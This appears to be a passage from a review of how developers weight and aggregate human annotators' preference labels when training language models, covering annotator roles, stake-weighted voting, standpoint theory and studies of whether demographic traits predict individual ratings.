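Each person's ballot in these systems is a prediction, and prediction errors can change the result even when the votes are counted fairly. Suppose 45 of 100 people prefer answer A and 55 prefer B, and the model predicts 85% of the first group and 65% of the second correctly. Its overall accuracy is 74%, a little better than LoRe's on PRISM, but it predicts 57.5 votes for A, so A wins even though most people prefer B.

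A model's errors could easily lean toward the majority's preferences. When someone has given only a few labels, the model has to rely on patterns learned from other people. If most of those people liked detailed answers, it will tend to overestimate how much a newcomer likes detail. People with unusual tastes and few labels then have a full vote, but that vote partly reflects the majority's preferences. Checking accuracy separately for people with few labels, and for people whose choices depart from the common pattern, would reveal this better than an overall figure.

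Freedman divides the distance between a jury's preferences and the current population's into three parts: errors in estimating jurors' weights, chance in who joined the jury, and change since jurors gave their labels. If the jury includes people recruited over the last $\omega$ periods and the population's preferences move by at most $\delta$ per period, the change since labelling adds at most $(\omega-1)\delta/2$. Keeping five years of jurors therefore adds at most two years' worth of drift. Keeping fewer years makes the jury smaller, and small juries represent a population's full range of preferences poorly. With six shared functions, halving the guaranteed limit on sampling error could take about 32 times as many jurors, whereas halving the error in an estimated average takes only about four times as many people.

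Much of the evidence for these methods also comes from simulated people. Freedman's estimated jurors ranked 86% to 91% of answer pairs in the same order as the simulated jurors they were meant to match, but Freedman had generated the simulated jurors by hand-picking weights for the same six moral concerns that the model then fitted. The result shows that the fitting works, but not whether six numbers can describe a real person's morals. The simulated raters in Barreto and colleagues' main experiment had tastes that were a simple sum of thirteen properties, which also suited the model. The profiles that Conitzer and colleagues would sample can even describe combinations of traits that no annotator had. Checking the predictions for those profiles would require finding people who match them and asking them.

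The weights take little storage. With ten shared functions, a million people's weights come to ten million numbers, far fewer than the billions of parameters in many language models. Counting votes takes little computation, because the system scores each candidate answer once on the ten functions and then applies everyone's weights. Freedman's method has to generate several candidate answers for every request, but the larger burden is collecting enough labels from enough people and keeping those labels linked to the people who gave them.

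A developer that can't keep individual records can model communities instead. *ComPO* (Kumar, Park and colleagues, 2024) collected preferences from Reddit and gave the language model the name of the subreddit, or discussion community, each one came from. This substantially improved the model's performance and avoided the privacy problems of individual feedback. But the method can't equalise influence within a subreddit, where the most active members still have the most influence, and it treats all its members as having the same taste.

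## Whether annotators supply evidence or hold a right to decide

A developer that has modelled every annotator still has to decide whether to treat their labels as evidence or as votes they have a right to cast. Labels treated as evidence should be weighted by how informative they are, whereas an annotator with a right to share in the decision has a vote that counts even when the developer is sure she is wrong. Coyne argues that AI companies rarely say which they mean, and distinguishes three roles that annotators can have.

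In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators apply the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to review, as teaching assistants grade exams using a professor's answer key. The developer can overrule any label it disagrees with, because the labels are meant only to reproduce its own view.

Annotators who supply evidence tell the developer something it doesn't already know. That may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or a community's opinion, such as whether most people find a word rude. A developer that ignores good evidence acts irrationally but doesn't wrong the annotators.

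In the authority role, annotators decide the matter because of who they are. Coyne compares them to a small legislature. A single crowd worker has no such authority, so Coyne requires that the group be a random or representative sample of the public and that the developer agree to be bound by its decisions.

Most of the dispute about identity turns on which role applies:

| Role | Whom to select | What disagreement means | What may change a person's weight |
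|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the developer would | Error, if it departs from the developer's view | Record of agreement with the developer |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Usually error by somebody | Accuracy, training, relevant experience |
| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample | Part of what the developer wants to measure | Group membership, to match the population |
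| Authority | A random or representative panel | A legitimate conflict that needs a fair rule | Perhaps stake, but not expertise or agreement with the developer |

The case for equal votes applies mainly to the last row. Respecting witnesses doesn't require giving them equal weight, and most paid annotators have never met Coyne's conditions for being more than witnesses or assistants.

Annotators sometimes disagree because the question is ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Both can answer consistently, so repeating the question won't expose the difference. Coyne suspects that vague instructions also leave annotators guessing at their role. A careful person could give different answers to "Which best fits company policy?", "Would most people find this offensive?" and "Should the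 system be able to say this?"

### Two pipelines from 2022

Coyne reads two well-known papers from 2022 as examples of different annotator roles. The example of extension is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI's researchers hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They compared candidates' flags for sensitive text and rankings of answers with their own, using a soft cutoff of 75% agreement, and scored the answers candidates wrote to sensitive prompts. The researchers acknowledge that they were "aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

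For legal reasons, OpenAI could not hire by demographic group, so during screening it asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech for. Coyne considers this part of the screening a minor inconsistency because it treats candidates as knowing something the researchers don't. But Coyne also allows that a developer may itself want to follow some outside standard, which seems to describe what OpenAI wanted here.

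Treating annotators as an extension of the developer's judgment also assumes that the developer has a single view. In an earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of a sample of comparisons, while hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77%. By that measure, the typical researcher would have missed a 75% cutoff. Agreement among the researchers rose to about 95% when they discussed the comparisons, so a developer that wants annotators to copy its judgment should first settle its own view. Leaving out the workers who agreed less often did not help in that project.

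For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not filter them by agreement. Its researchers later found that they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time. Coyne interprets this approach as treating the workers as sources of evidence, because the researchers hoped for the "wisdom of the crowd". Coyne also criticises the researchers for running a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which would have mixed their own views into the evidence. But the Anthropic paper describes the channel as a way to check that pay was fair and let workers report problems. OpenAI, not Anthropic, answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room.

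Anthropic still chose its workers. It invited US-based people with Mechanical Turk's "master" qualification, after finding in informal spot checks that work from the general and international pool was considerably worse. It then looked at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied, and banned a few others for very poor work.

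Screening of either kind uses identity, even if the training that follows ignores it. If $a_i$ is candidate $i$'s rate of agreement with the researchers, a strict version of OpenAI's cutoff sets the weight

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_i \ge 0.75, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Suppose 100 people apply to be annotators. Sixty like cautious answers, as the researchers do, and agree with the researchers 80% of the time. The other 40 like blunt answers and agree with the researchers 65% of the time. If applicants must match the researchers' answers on at least 15 of 20 test questions, about 48 of the first group and 10 of the second pass. The test cuts the share of people who like blunt answers from 40% to 17% before anyone labels training data. Pooled training then gives equal weight to each hired annotator's labels, but the 42 rejected applicants have zero weight, and the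 finished dataset has no record of them.

OpenAI's researchers selected annotators from anonymised records, so they judged candidates by what they had done without seeing who they were. Anthropic accepted only US workers, however well others might have done on a test. Under extension, the first practice is exactly right. The second is harder to defend in any role unless location predicts the quality of the work, which Anthropic says it did not study systematically.

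### One dose and one joke

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old, and annotators choose between two answers with different doses. One annotator is a pharmacist who is right about such questions 90% of the time. The other five are each right 60% of the time, and they all disagree with the pharmacist.

- Under extension, the weights depend on who follows the company's policy. If the company uses an old dosing chart and the pharmacist uses a newer one, the pharmacist loses weight for being right.
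- Under evidence, the best weights for accuracy give the pharmacist 2.20 and the five others about 2.03 together, so the pharmacist's answer wins.
- Under authority, the five win by five votes to one.

On medical questions, it makes sense to treat annotators' judgments only as evidence, as Coyne recommends, because a vote can't make a dose safe and developers have no special knowledge of medicine.

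Now suppose a user asks for a joke about immigrants' accents. Of 100 annotators, 20 are immigrants, while immigrants make up 10% of the population. Eighty per cent of the immigrants find the joke offensive, as do 30% of the others. Suppose everyone who finds it offensive would vote to stop the chatbot from telling it.

| Purpose of the labels | Weights | Share against the joke |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled training, no stated purpose | Equal within the pool | 40% |
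| Estimate community opinion | Immigrants count for 10% of the total | 35% |
| Find out whether immigrants mind | Immigrants only | 80% |
| Decide by an equal vote of the public | Equal, in a representative panel | 35% |
| Decide by a vote weighted by stake | Each immigrant counts ten times | 56% |

The table has no row for extension because the company's taste decides the answer in that role, and a good annotator has learned that taste. Under the other roles, the same labels produce figures from 35% to 80%. Coyne would treat offensiveness as evidence about community opinion and would give the reward model the percentage instead of a yes or no. But "the community" could mean everyone or only the people the joke is about, and the answer depends heavily on which group is meant.

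### More weight for people with more at stake

The last row of the table rests on Bachmann and colleagues' objection to equal weights, that AI systems affect some people more than others. The InstructGPT paper similarly suggests that when a text disproportionately affects a minority group, the labels of annotators from that group might count for more.

*Democracy and Proportionality*, by Brighouse and Fleurbaey, gives the fullest defence of the view that power over a decision should be proportional to people's stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are appropriate only when stakes are equal. They think that giving unaffected people as much say as those who bear the consequences is itself a failure of respect.

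They also prove that stake weights can lead to good outcomes. Let $I_i(x)$ measure how well person $i$'s interests fare under option $x$, and let $f$ be an increasing function. When people choose between $x$ and $y$, give each person the weight

$$w_i = |f(I_i(x)) - f(I_i(y))|.$$

If everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the total weight behind each option equals the total gain of the people who do better under it. So $x$ wins exactly when $\sum_i f(I_i(x))$ is larger than $\sum_i f(I_i(y))$. If $f$ leaves interests unchanged, the option with the higher average interest wins, so one person with 10 at stake would outvote nine people with 1 each. If $f$ is a square root, the rule also favours people who are badly off. Lifting someone from 1 to 4 counts for 1, while lifting them from 16 to 19 counts for only 0.36.

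A developer that knew everyone's stakes could still have reason to hold a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that stakes show how much a decision matters to someone, but not which option is better for them. A developer can know that immigrants have more at stake in jokes about accents without knowing whether they find a given joke cruel or funny.

Putting a number on the stakes is the harder problem. In the joke example, the verdict changes once each immigrant counts for more than six other people, and nobody could say with confidence whether the right figure is four or eight. The theorem also requires separate weights for each pair of options, and a preference dataset may contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), which defends weighting by stakes, accepts that stakes can be uncertain, impossible to compare, or deliberately misreported. Where no common scale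 exists, it suggests reporting affected groups separately instead of combining their stakes into one number. For the joke, that would mean publishing both 80% and 30%, and someone would then have to choose between them and defend the choice.

Some rules can limit the damage from a bad estimate. Angell and Huseby's *The All Affected Principle* discusses a proposal by Robert Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. An immigrant could use most of it on questions about accent jokes and have little left for questions about pensions. People would then have equal power over the whole set of questions, though not on each one. Wojtowicz and colleagues describe a welfare floor, which raises the weight of people whom the model would harm, and an externality bound, which lowers the weight of anyone whose preferences would harm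 everyone else by more than a set amount. A developer that uses both would protect people with a great deal at stake without letting one extreme preference dominate.

### Whether people who live with a harm see it better

Another argument for giving the same people more weight is that they know more. Standpoint theory, which began in feminist philosophy, holds that people in marginalised groups can gain knowledge that others lack. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025) applies it to AI, and gives the example of a Black woman in the United States who recognises certain patterns of behaviour better than others do. In Coyne's terms, such annotators supply evidence about facts. The argument supports recruiting many kinds of people, whatever their share of the population, so that someone notices each kind of harm.

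Treating annotators as sources of evidence justifies different weights than the argument about stakes does. A person who has much to lose but no special insight deserves more weight only because of that stake. A social worker who has spent twenty years with refugees may have insight without sharing their stake.

Standpoint theorists hold that people achieve a standpoint, partly by reflecting on their situation, and that belonging to a group isn't enough. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, likewise rejects using checkboxes for age, gender and race to measure expertise, but it cites a study in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled material about it more accurately than paid crowd workers did.

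Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, ran an experiment that separates having an experience from reflecting on it. They asked 104 people to rate the harm of ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender from 1 to 5. They recruited half for relevant experience, such as having migrated, and half for lacking it. Before rating, some people in each half had a short guided conversation with an AI system about their own connection to the topic.

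People recruited for having the experience found the posts more relevant to them, but their harm ratings did not detectably differ from those of people recruited for lacking it. The conversation raised the average rating from 2.78 to 3.12, and ratings rose most among people recruited for lacking the experience. Agreement between annotators, already very low, fell further. Munir and colleagues conclude that experience affects labels when something brings it to mind, which fits the view that developing a standpoint takes work.

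The result counts against giving people extra weight for insight just because they report an identity or experience, but it doesn't show that they lack insight. The posts had no answer key, so nobody can tell whether the higher ratings were more accurate, and some participants may have guessed what the researchers hoped to see. Seven of the 52 people recruited for lacking an experience also turned out to have it.

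Annotators can sometimes report the limits of their own knowledge. *Label from Somewhere* (2026) asked annotators to reflect on their position as they worked, and one wrote of having no "first-hand understanding of disability challenges". OpenAI's contractors could skip questions that required expertise they lacked, which amounts to giving themselves a weight of zero on those questions. Self-reporting lets weights vary by question without a demographic form, but it depends on annotators recognizing what they don't know. Some annotators in the 2026 study also found the reflection uncomfortable or painful.

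This uncertainty matters little when the question is how something affects the annotators themselves. For example, if a developer wants to know whether a joke hurts immigrants, immigrants who say it hurts them are reporting their own experience, which everyone else has to guess at.

### Knowing better and having the right to rule

Giving expert annotators more weight can look like giving them power over everyone else. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, calls the inference from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows more medicine than the patient, but the right to operate comes from the patient's consent. In politics hardly anyone has consented, so Estlund holds that a claim to superior wisdom can justify authority only if nobody could reasonably reject it.

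The economist Bryan Caplan objected that a majority bosses people just as much as a panel of experts does. In Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund agreed, but added that some bosses are legitimate, though not merely because they know best. Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is still a better reason than "because there are more of us". He also argued that Estlund's test of acceptability comes close to assuming democracy to defend it.

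In *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, Caplan reports the philosopher Jason Brennan's argument that incompetent voters should not hold power over others. The argument doesn't require experts to have any special right to that power. It naturally supports removing annotators who never read the answers, but it is a weak reason for removing people who disagree about satire, because the developer would first need a standard of competence that the disagreement doesn't call into question.

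Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, rejects expert rule without relying on Estlund's test. Viehoff argues that following an expert makes sense only if it helps people act on the reasons they already have, and it can't help if identifying the expert is as hard as answering the question. Parents can check a pharmacist's licence more easily than they can check a dose, but people who disagree about religious jokes will disagree just as much about who is an expert on them.

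These objections don't count against giving the pharmacist extra weight on the dose, because that weight doesn't depend on a right to rule. They do apply to the question of how far a chatbot should let parents make their own choices about medicine. Pharmacists know the risks better than most people do, but they don't know better than others how much risk is worth accepting for that freedom. Brighouse and Fleurbaey similarly accept extra votes for the better informed when everyone has the same interests, but where interests conflict, they want experts to persuade voters instead of outvoting them. A developer could have pharmacists brief the annotators before they vote on how cautious the chatbot should be, though one bad briefing could mislead them all.

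Evidence and authority can also work together. Estlund compares democracy to a jury, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. Estlund notes that if only fairness mattered, a society could toss a coin instead of voting. Coyne thinks evidence and authority are the most plausible combination. Extension and authority, however, can't be combined, because a developer that selects people for agreeing with it removes the independence that gave them authority.

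Coyne classes the juries of Gordon and colleagues as a case of authority. That is generous by this standard, because whoever runs the software picks the jury, the people in the dataset were not a random panel, and no one had agreed to be bound by their decisions.

### Splitting annotation into separate questions

Coyne's main advice is that developers replace the single overall judgment with separate ones, each with its own annotators, instructions and rule for combining labels. Coyne would let the company decide its chatbot's tone, have knowledgeable people check facts, ask a sample of the community what is offensive, and let a representative panel decide how the chatbot handles political controversy.

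A single comparison of two answers about paracetamol mixes the dose, the warnings and the tone, and no single weight for the pharmacist's judgment suits all three. Asking about each separately lets the developer give the pharmacist a large weight on the dose and an ordinary one on the rest. Coyne also cites earlier work in which labels for separate aspects gave better results than overall labels.

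Voting on questions separately can produce a bad overall result, however. Suppose three annotators vote separately on whether answers should include a warning, a joke and a list of sources. Each annotator values a different one of these at 3 and the other two at −1.

| | Warning | Joke | Sources | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | +3 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Ben | −1 | +3 | −1 | +1 |
| Carla | −1 | −1 | +3 | +1 |
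| Majority | Against | Against | Against | |

Each feature loses by two votes to one, so the chatbot gives an answer with none of them, although all three people would rather have all of them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey describe this as a known paradox of referendums. Weighting votes by stake avoids the paradox, since each feature would then win by 3 to 2, but it requires the developer to measure stakes after all.

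The developer must also combine the parts into one reward, for example

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{accuracy}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{caution}}.$$

If one answer scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for caution, and another scores 0 and 1, the larger weight $\lambda$ decides between them, however carefully the developer chose the annotators for each part. Anthropic had a similar problem in 2022. Its workers picked the more helpful reply in one set of conversations and the more harmful reply in the other, so the two sets led conversations in different directions. Its researchers believed that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. Coyne admits that the weights must be chosen separately, and says that developers must ask again which of the three roles should decide them.

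As with weights that vary by topic, whoever sorts the questions gains power over the result. Coyne's test sorts them by whether answers are judged against an independent fact, a community's opinion, or neither. People who disagree about the answer to a question often also disagree about which kind of question it is. Some believers think mocking a prophet is wrong regardless of anyone's opinion, which would make it a matter of fact. A pollster would treat it as a matter of opinion, and a free-speech campaigner might say it isn't for the public to decide.

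This sorting can easily go wrong, as it does in one of Coyne's own examples. Coyne would have a representative panel decide whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer, despite accepting that who won is a matter of fact. Coyne's own method would split this into two questions. Evidence should settle who won, and the panel should decide at most whether the chatbot discusses elections.

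When the kind of standard doesn't settle the annotators' role, Coyne adds other considerations. Companies have some claim over how their products speak, and extension keeps responsibility for harm with the company. But a few developers have no obvious right to make choices that affect the whole public. These considerations often conflict, and a company that weighs them has an interest in the result.

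Bachmann and colleagues think the public should decide such questions about weights, perhaps through a council advised by experts. Someone would then have to choose the council's members and its voting rule. Equal votes are a sensible rule because unequal votes would need yet another decision to justify them, but who gets a seat remains open.

Until such a council exists, developers will assign the roles themselves. Coyne warns that a company can advertise its annotators as independent experts or public representatives while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the harm its model does. Outsiders could check for this if the company had to state the annotators' role for each type of question before seeing the labels, and then report how often it overruled the annotators. Without these requirements, the company could treat the same split among annotators as an error if it disliked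 the majority's answer, or as a public decision if it liked that answer.

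## How far group membership predicts what people prefer

Developers who recruit a representative panel, or give some groups extra weight, usually assume that people in the same group tend to choose alike. If women and men gave the same labels on average, a panel of women would train much the same model as a panel of men. Some researchers test this assumption by comparing groups' average ratings. Others check whether an annotator's age or ethnicity helps a model predict that person's next label. Groups can differ clearly on average even when membership is nearly useless for predicting one person's choices.

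### Datasets that record who gave each rating

Comparing groups properly requires many people to rate the same answers, but most annotation projects use only three to five raters per item. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. They aimed for equal numbers of raters in twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, and removed 19 people for poor work. About 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe" and 33% were "unsafe".

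People of the same ethnicity still disagreed. Latino raters agreed with each other most by a standard reliability statistic, but White raters agreed most by the share who chose the most common answer. Aroyo and colleagues conclude that some demographic traits influence safety ratings more than others, though their main results don't give the size of any trait's influence. For occupation, they do report that safety experts disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of conversations, mostly because the experts called a conversation unsafe and the crowd called it safe.

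Combinations of traits are harder to study. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) models safety ratings by gender, ethnicity and education together. For some combinations, the estimated extra effect is close to zero but could plausibly lie anywhere from −3.8 to +3.1 on the model's scale, a range too wide to show whether the combination matters.

PRISM, released in 2024, covers far more of the world, with 1,500 participants from 75 countries. But each of its prompts has only one annotator (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025). If Brazilians and Kenyans give different labels, they may have been talking to the models about different things. The part of the dataset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity contains 473 people, all in the United States and Britain.

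Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, ran a survey that avoids this problem. The 15,000 participants came from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, in samples that matched each country's population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests and chose among four prepared answers to each. For a typical request, one answer leaned towards traditional values, one leaned towards secular values, one balanced the two, and one was a language model's default answer. For other requests, the answers contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security.

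In all five countries, people's average choices were close to the balanced answers, but substantial numbers leaned each way on both scales. Nationality may shift the average, but it doesn't predict most of a person's outlook. Chua and colleagues give an example from Malaysia of how people in one country can reasonably differ. Some will accept 1957 as the year of the country's independence, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and others will accept 1963, when Malaysia was formed with Sabah and Sarawak.

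Language models varied much less than people. In English, all 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested gave mostly secular and self-expressive answers, but only 41% of people scored in that range. Developers usually have a model write its candidate answers independently. When the models did this in sets of four, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. Annotators can't show a preference for traditional answers if every option is secular, so two groups that disagree about religion could give very similar labels.

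When the researchers told a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then tested whether training could teach a model a chosen value, using PRISM's prompts and an AI judge in place of human annotators. Models fine-tuned on the usual answers beat the originals by the judge's standard only about half the time, as they would by chance, compared with roughly 70% to 90% of the time for models fine-tuned on the more varied answers.

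Zhang and colleagues used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. At least ten people judged the same answers for each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare how different groups judged the same material. The typical annotator made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, which also makes it easier to separate a person's tastes from their group's.

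A gap between groups can also come from the wording of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey researchers repeatedly find questions that work differently across demographic and cultural groups. If older and younger annotators understand "helpful" differently, a clearer question might fix that, but giving more weight to older annotators' answers won't.

### From a group's average to one person

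The ecological fallacy is inferring a person's view from the average of their group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) illustrate it in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* with earlier work suggesting that white annotators are more likely on average to label African-American English as toxic, which doesn't mean that a particular white annotator will do so.

Suppose two groups of equal size choose between a cautious answer and a blunt one. Group A chooses the cautious answer 60% of the time, and group B 45% of the time. If everyone has a lasting preference and follows it 90% of the time, then 62.5% of people in A and about 44% in B prefer the cautious answer. A developer wants to guess what one person will choose next.

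| What the developer knows | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 52.5% |
| The person's group | 57.5% |
| One earlier choice on a similar question | 82% |
| The group and one earlier choice | 82% |

If the developer knows nothing about a person, the best guess is always "cautious", which is right 52.5% of the time. Knowing the person's group lets the developer guess "blunt" for members of B, which raises accuracy by five points, to 57.5%. Guessing that the person will repeat an earlier choice is right with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Once the developer knows an earlier choice, also knowing the group never changes the best guess. For example, someone in B who chose the cautious answer last time is still 80% likely to choose it again.

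Variances show how little of the difference between people lies between the groups. Let $p$ be a person's chance of choosing the cautious answer, which is 0.9 or 0.1. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \underbrace{0.0056}_{\text{between groups}} + \underbrace{0.1538}_{\text{within groups}} = 0.1594.$$

Group membership accounts for 3.5% of the lasting variation in what people want.

If 70% of A and 55% of B chose the cautious answer, the gap would still be 15 points, but knowing someone's group wouldn't improve the guesses, because the best guess would be "cautious" for everybody.

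Group averages can still greatly affect a trained model, because training combines thousands of choices and individual differences cancel out. With 1,000 people from each group, a developer could measure the 15-point gap to within about four points. Reinforcement learning can then magnify the gap, as Halpern and colleagues explain. If $k$, the strength of this effect, is again 10 and the starting model gives both answers equally often, a model trained only on A's choices gives the cautious answer 98% of the time, and one trained only on B's gives it 12% of the time. The models differ this much even though a developer who knew only someone's group would guess that person's choice wrongly more than 40% of the time.

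### Predicting an annotator's ratings

In 2023, Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether demographic traits improve a model that already learns from each annotator's ratings. They used 111,780 ratings of online comments by 5,002 Americans, simplified to "toxic" or "not toxic". Their basic model had a shared language model and a separate output layer for each annotator. A second version added a layer for each demographic group, defined by gender, age, education or sexual orientation. A third kept those extra layers but shuffled people among the groups, to check whether any gain came from real membership or just from a larger model.

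| Accuracy score (macro F1, out of 100) | Personal layers only | Real groups added | Shuffled groups added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 68.0 | 67.7 | 67.6 |
| Women | 62.2 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Non-binary people | 56.3 | 56.8 | 58.0 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, for these groups or any others. The sample contained only 23 non-binary people, so their scores varied by six or seven points between runs, and the test could have missed a real effect for that group. Any real effect for men or women is probably small.

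However, the study tested one trait at a time, and each annotator had already given about 22 ratings. Demographic traits might help more in combination, or for annotators with no earlier ratings. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested both possibilities on a larger collection of 147,297 ratings by 2,614 American annotators, who judged how intimate, offensive, polite, safe or positive a text was. The safety ratings came from DICES. The researchers trained Llama 3 to predict each person's rating from the text. They gave some versions the person's age, gender, race and education, some an arbitrary personal code, and some both.

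When the model predicted known annotators' ratings of new texts, adding demographic traits to the text improved its predictions, but adding each annotator's code improved them far more. Adding the traits to the code made no substantial difference, as in the table of guesses above. Neither helped the model predict ratings by people it had never seen. The codes couldn't help because they carry no information about a new person. But if the model had learned how race or education relates to ratings, the traits should have improved its predictions for at least some new people.

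To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared annotators who had a unique combination of the four traits with annotators who shared theirs with many others. Demographic traits clearly improved predictions only for people with unique combinations, with no consistent gain for people with common ones. If the data contains only one Asian woman in her fifties with a doctorate, those traits identify her, and the model can use them to link her to her ratings of other texts.

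Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, seem to have found the opposite. They predicted how offensive individual annotators would rate a comment on a scale from 0 to 4, and measured the average error.

| Information given to the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 |
| Text and a code | 0.92 |
| Text and demographic traits | 0.79 |
| Text and survey answers | 0.79 |
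| Text, demographic traits and survey answers | 0.69 |

The survey asked people about their experience of the internet, including which kinds of site they used and whether they thought toxic comments were a problem. Using the answers together with demographic traits cut the error by 22%, while using the codes slightly increased it.

The dataset had no personal identifiers, so Fleisig and colleagues created these codes by assigning one to each distinct set of demographic and survey answers. More than 91% of these sets matched only one annotator, so the full description was nearly always unique too. The test also appears to have held out comments rather than people, so some of the improvement may have come from recognising individuals, as in the 2025 experiment. Fleisig and colleagues suspect that the codes failed because their language model made better use of descriptions in words than of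 arbitrary labels. Gordon and colleagues' jury system used the same ratings with a design that handles codes well. Fleisig and colleagues report that adding codes to demographic traits cut that system's error from 0.81 to 0.61.

The evidence for any single trait is weaker still. Models given the text and the person's race had an error of 0.88, the same as models given only the text. Models given gender or political leaning instead had an error of 1.0. Since a model can learn to ignore a trait that doesn't help, the increase suggests that variation in training can change the error by as much as the gains in question. The best single item, with an error of 0.87, was the person's opinion on whether toxic comments are a problem, but asking for that opinion is already close to asking for a label.

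The two lines of research also used different baselines. In their 2023 experiment, Orlikowski and colleagues tested how much demographic traits add to a person's labeling record and found that they add almost nothing. Fleisig and colleagues tested how much traits add to the text alone. A trait can be a weak clue when nothing else is known about a person and become redundant once a few of that person's labels are available.

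Gains in predicting ratings may overstate how much demographic traits would help predict the comparisons that developers usually collect. If one group rates every comment half a point harsher than another on a five-point scale, learning this would reduce a model's average error in predicting ratings. It wouldn't help the model predict which of two answers someone prefers, because the half-point applies to both.

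How well group membership predicts ratings also depends on the topic. Orlikowski and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that differences are strongest when the content concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ people rate homophobic comments. They also cite a study of more general tasks that found no relevant association with gender. Fleisig and colleagues built a second model to identify whom a comment targets. Among annotators who belonged to the targeted group, demographic and survey information reduced prediction error from 0.89 to 0.73. Most comments in a general collection don't concern most annotators' groups, so an average over all comments can hide a real difference on the few that do.

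### Training models on different panels

Predicting labels only indirectly tests whether the choice of panel matters. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on different groups' ratings and compared the results. They recruited 1,095 people through the research site Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness.

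All the prompts concerned gender. A model without safety training wrote the responses, sometimes with an instruction to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy, an empathetic person or a promoter of equality. The resulting responses gave people more to disagree about than the similar answers that Zhang and colleagues warn against. About three people rated each response, and their ratings differed in 85% of cases.

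Ali and colleagues estimated the effect of each trait with the others held constant. They describe men as rating responses "18% less toxic", but the figure is a change in odds. To make the results easier to interpret, the last column below shows how often a group would agree with a description if the comparison group agreed half the time.

| Group and comparison group | Description | Odds ratio | Agreement, against 50% |
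|---|---|---|---|
| Men, women | Toxic | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, women | Stereotyped | 0.79 | 44% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Emotionally aware | 1.27 | 56% |
| Conservatives, liberals | Sensitive | 1.28 | 56% |
| Black, White | Emotionally aware | 1.44 | 59% |
| Black, White | Sensitive | 1.58 | 61% |
| Aged 51–60, aged 18–30 | Helpful | 0.59 | 37% |

These seven effects were the only significant ones out of 70. If no trait mattered, three or four would be expected by chance, but several of the seven are too strong to dismiss as chance. Living in Germany instead of the United States made no significant difference to any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Agreement about toxicity within the six groups compared in training ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

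The researchers then used DPO to train seven open-weight models, with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1 and marked each one as emotionally aware or not. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. The share of responses marked emotionally aware was 4.9 percentage points higher for models trained on liberals' ratings than for those trained on conservatives', and 4.6 points higher for models trained on White participants' ratings than for those trained on Black participants'.

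Training on all participants' toxicity ratings also made the models more emotionally aware. But which group's ratings were used made a significant difference only to the quality that the group had rated. For example, models trained on women's toxicity ratings were about as emotionally aware as models trained on men's.

Other design choices changed toxicity more than the choice between women's and men's ratings did.

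| Choice | Difference in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | 0.035 |
| A five-point scale instead of agree or disagree | 0.044 |
| Every rating instead of the majority's | 0.084 |
| DPO instead of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method | 0.139 |

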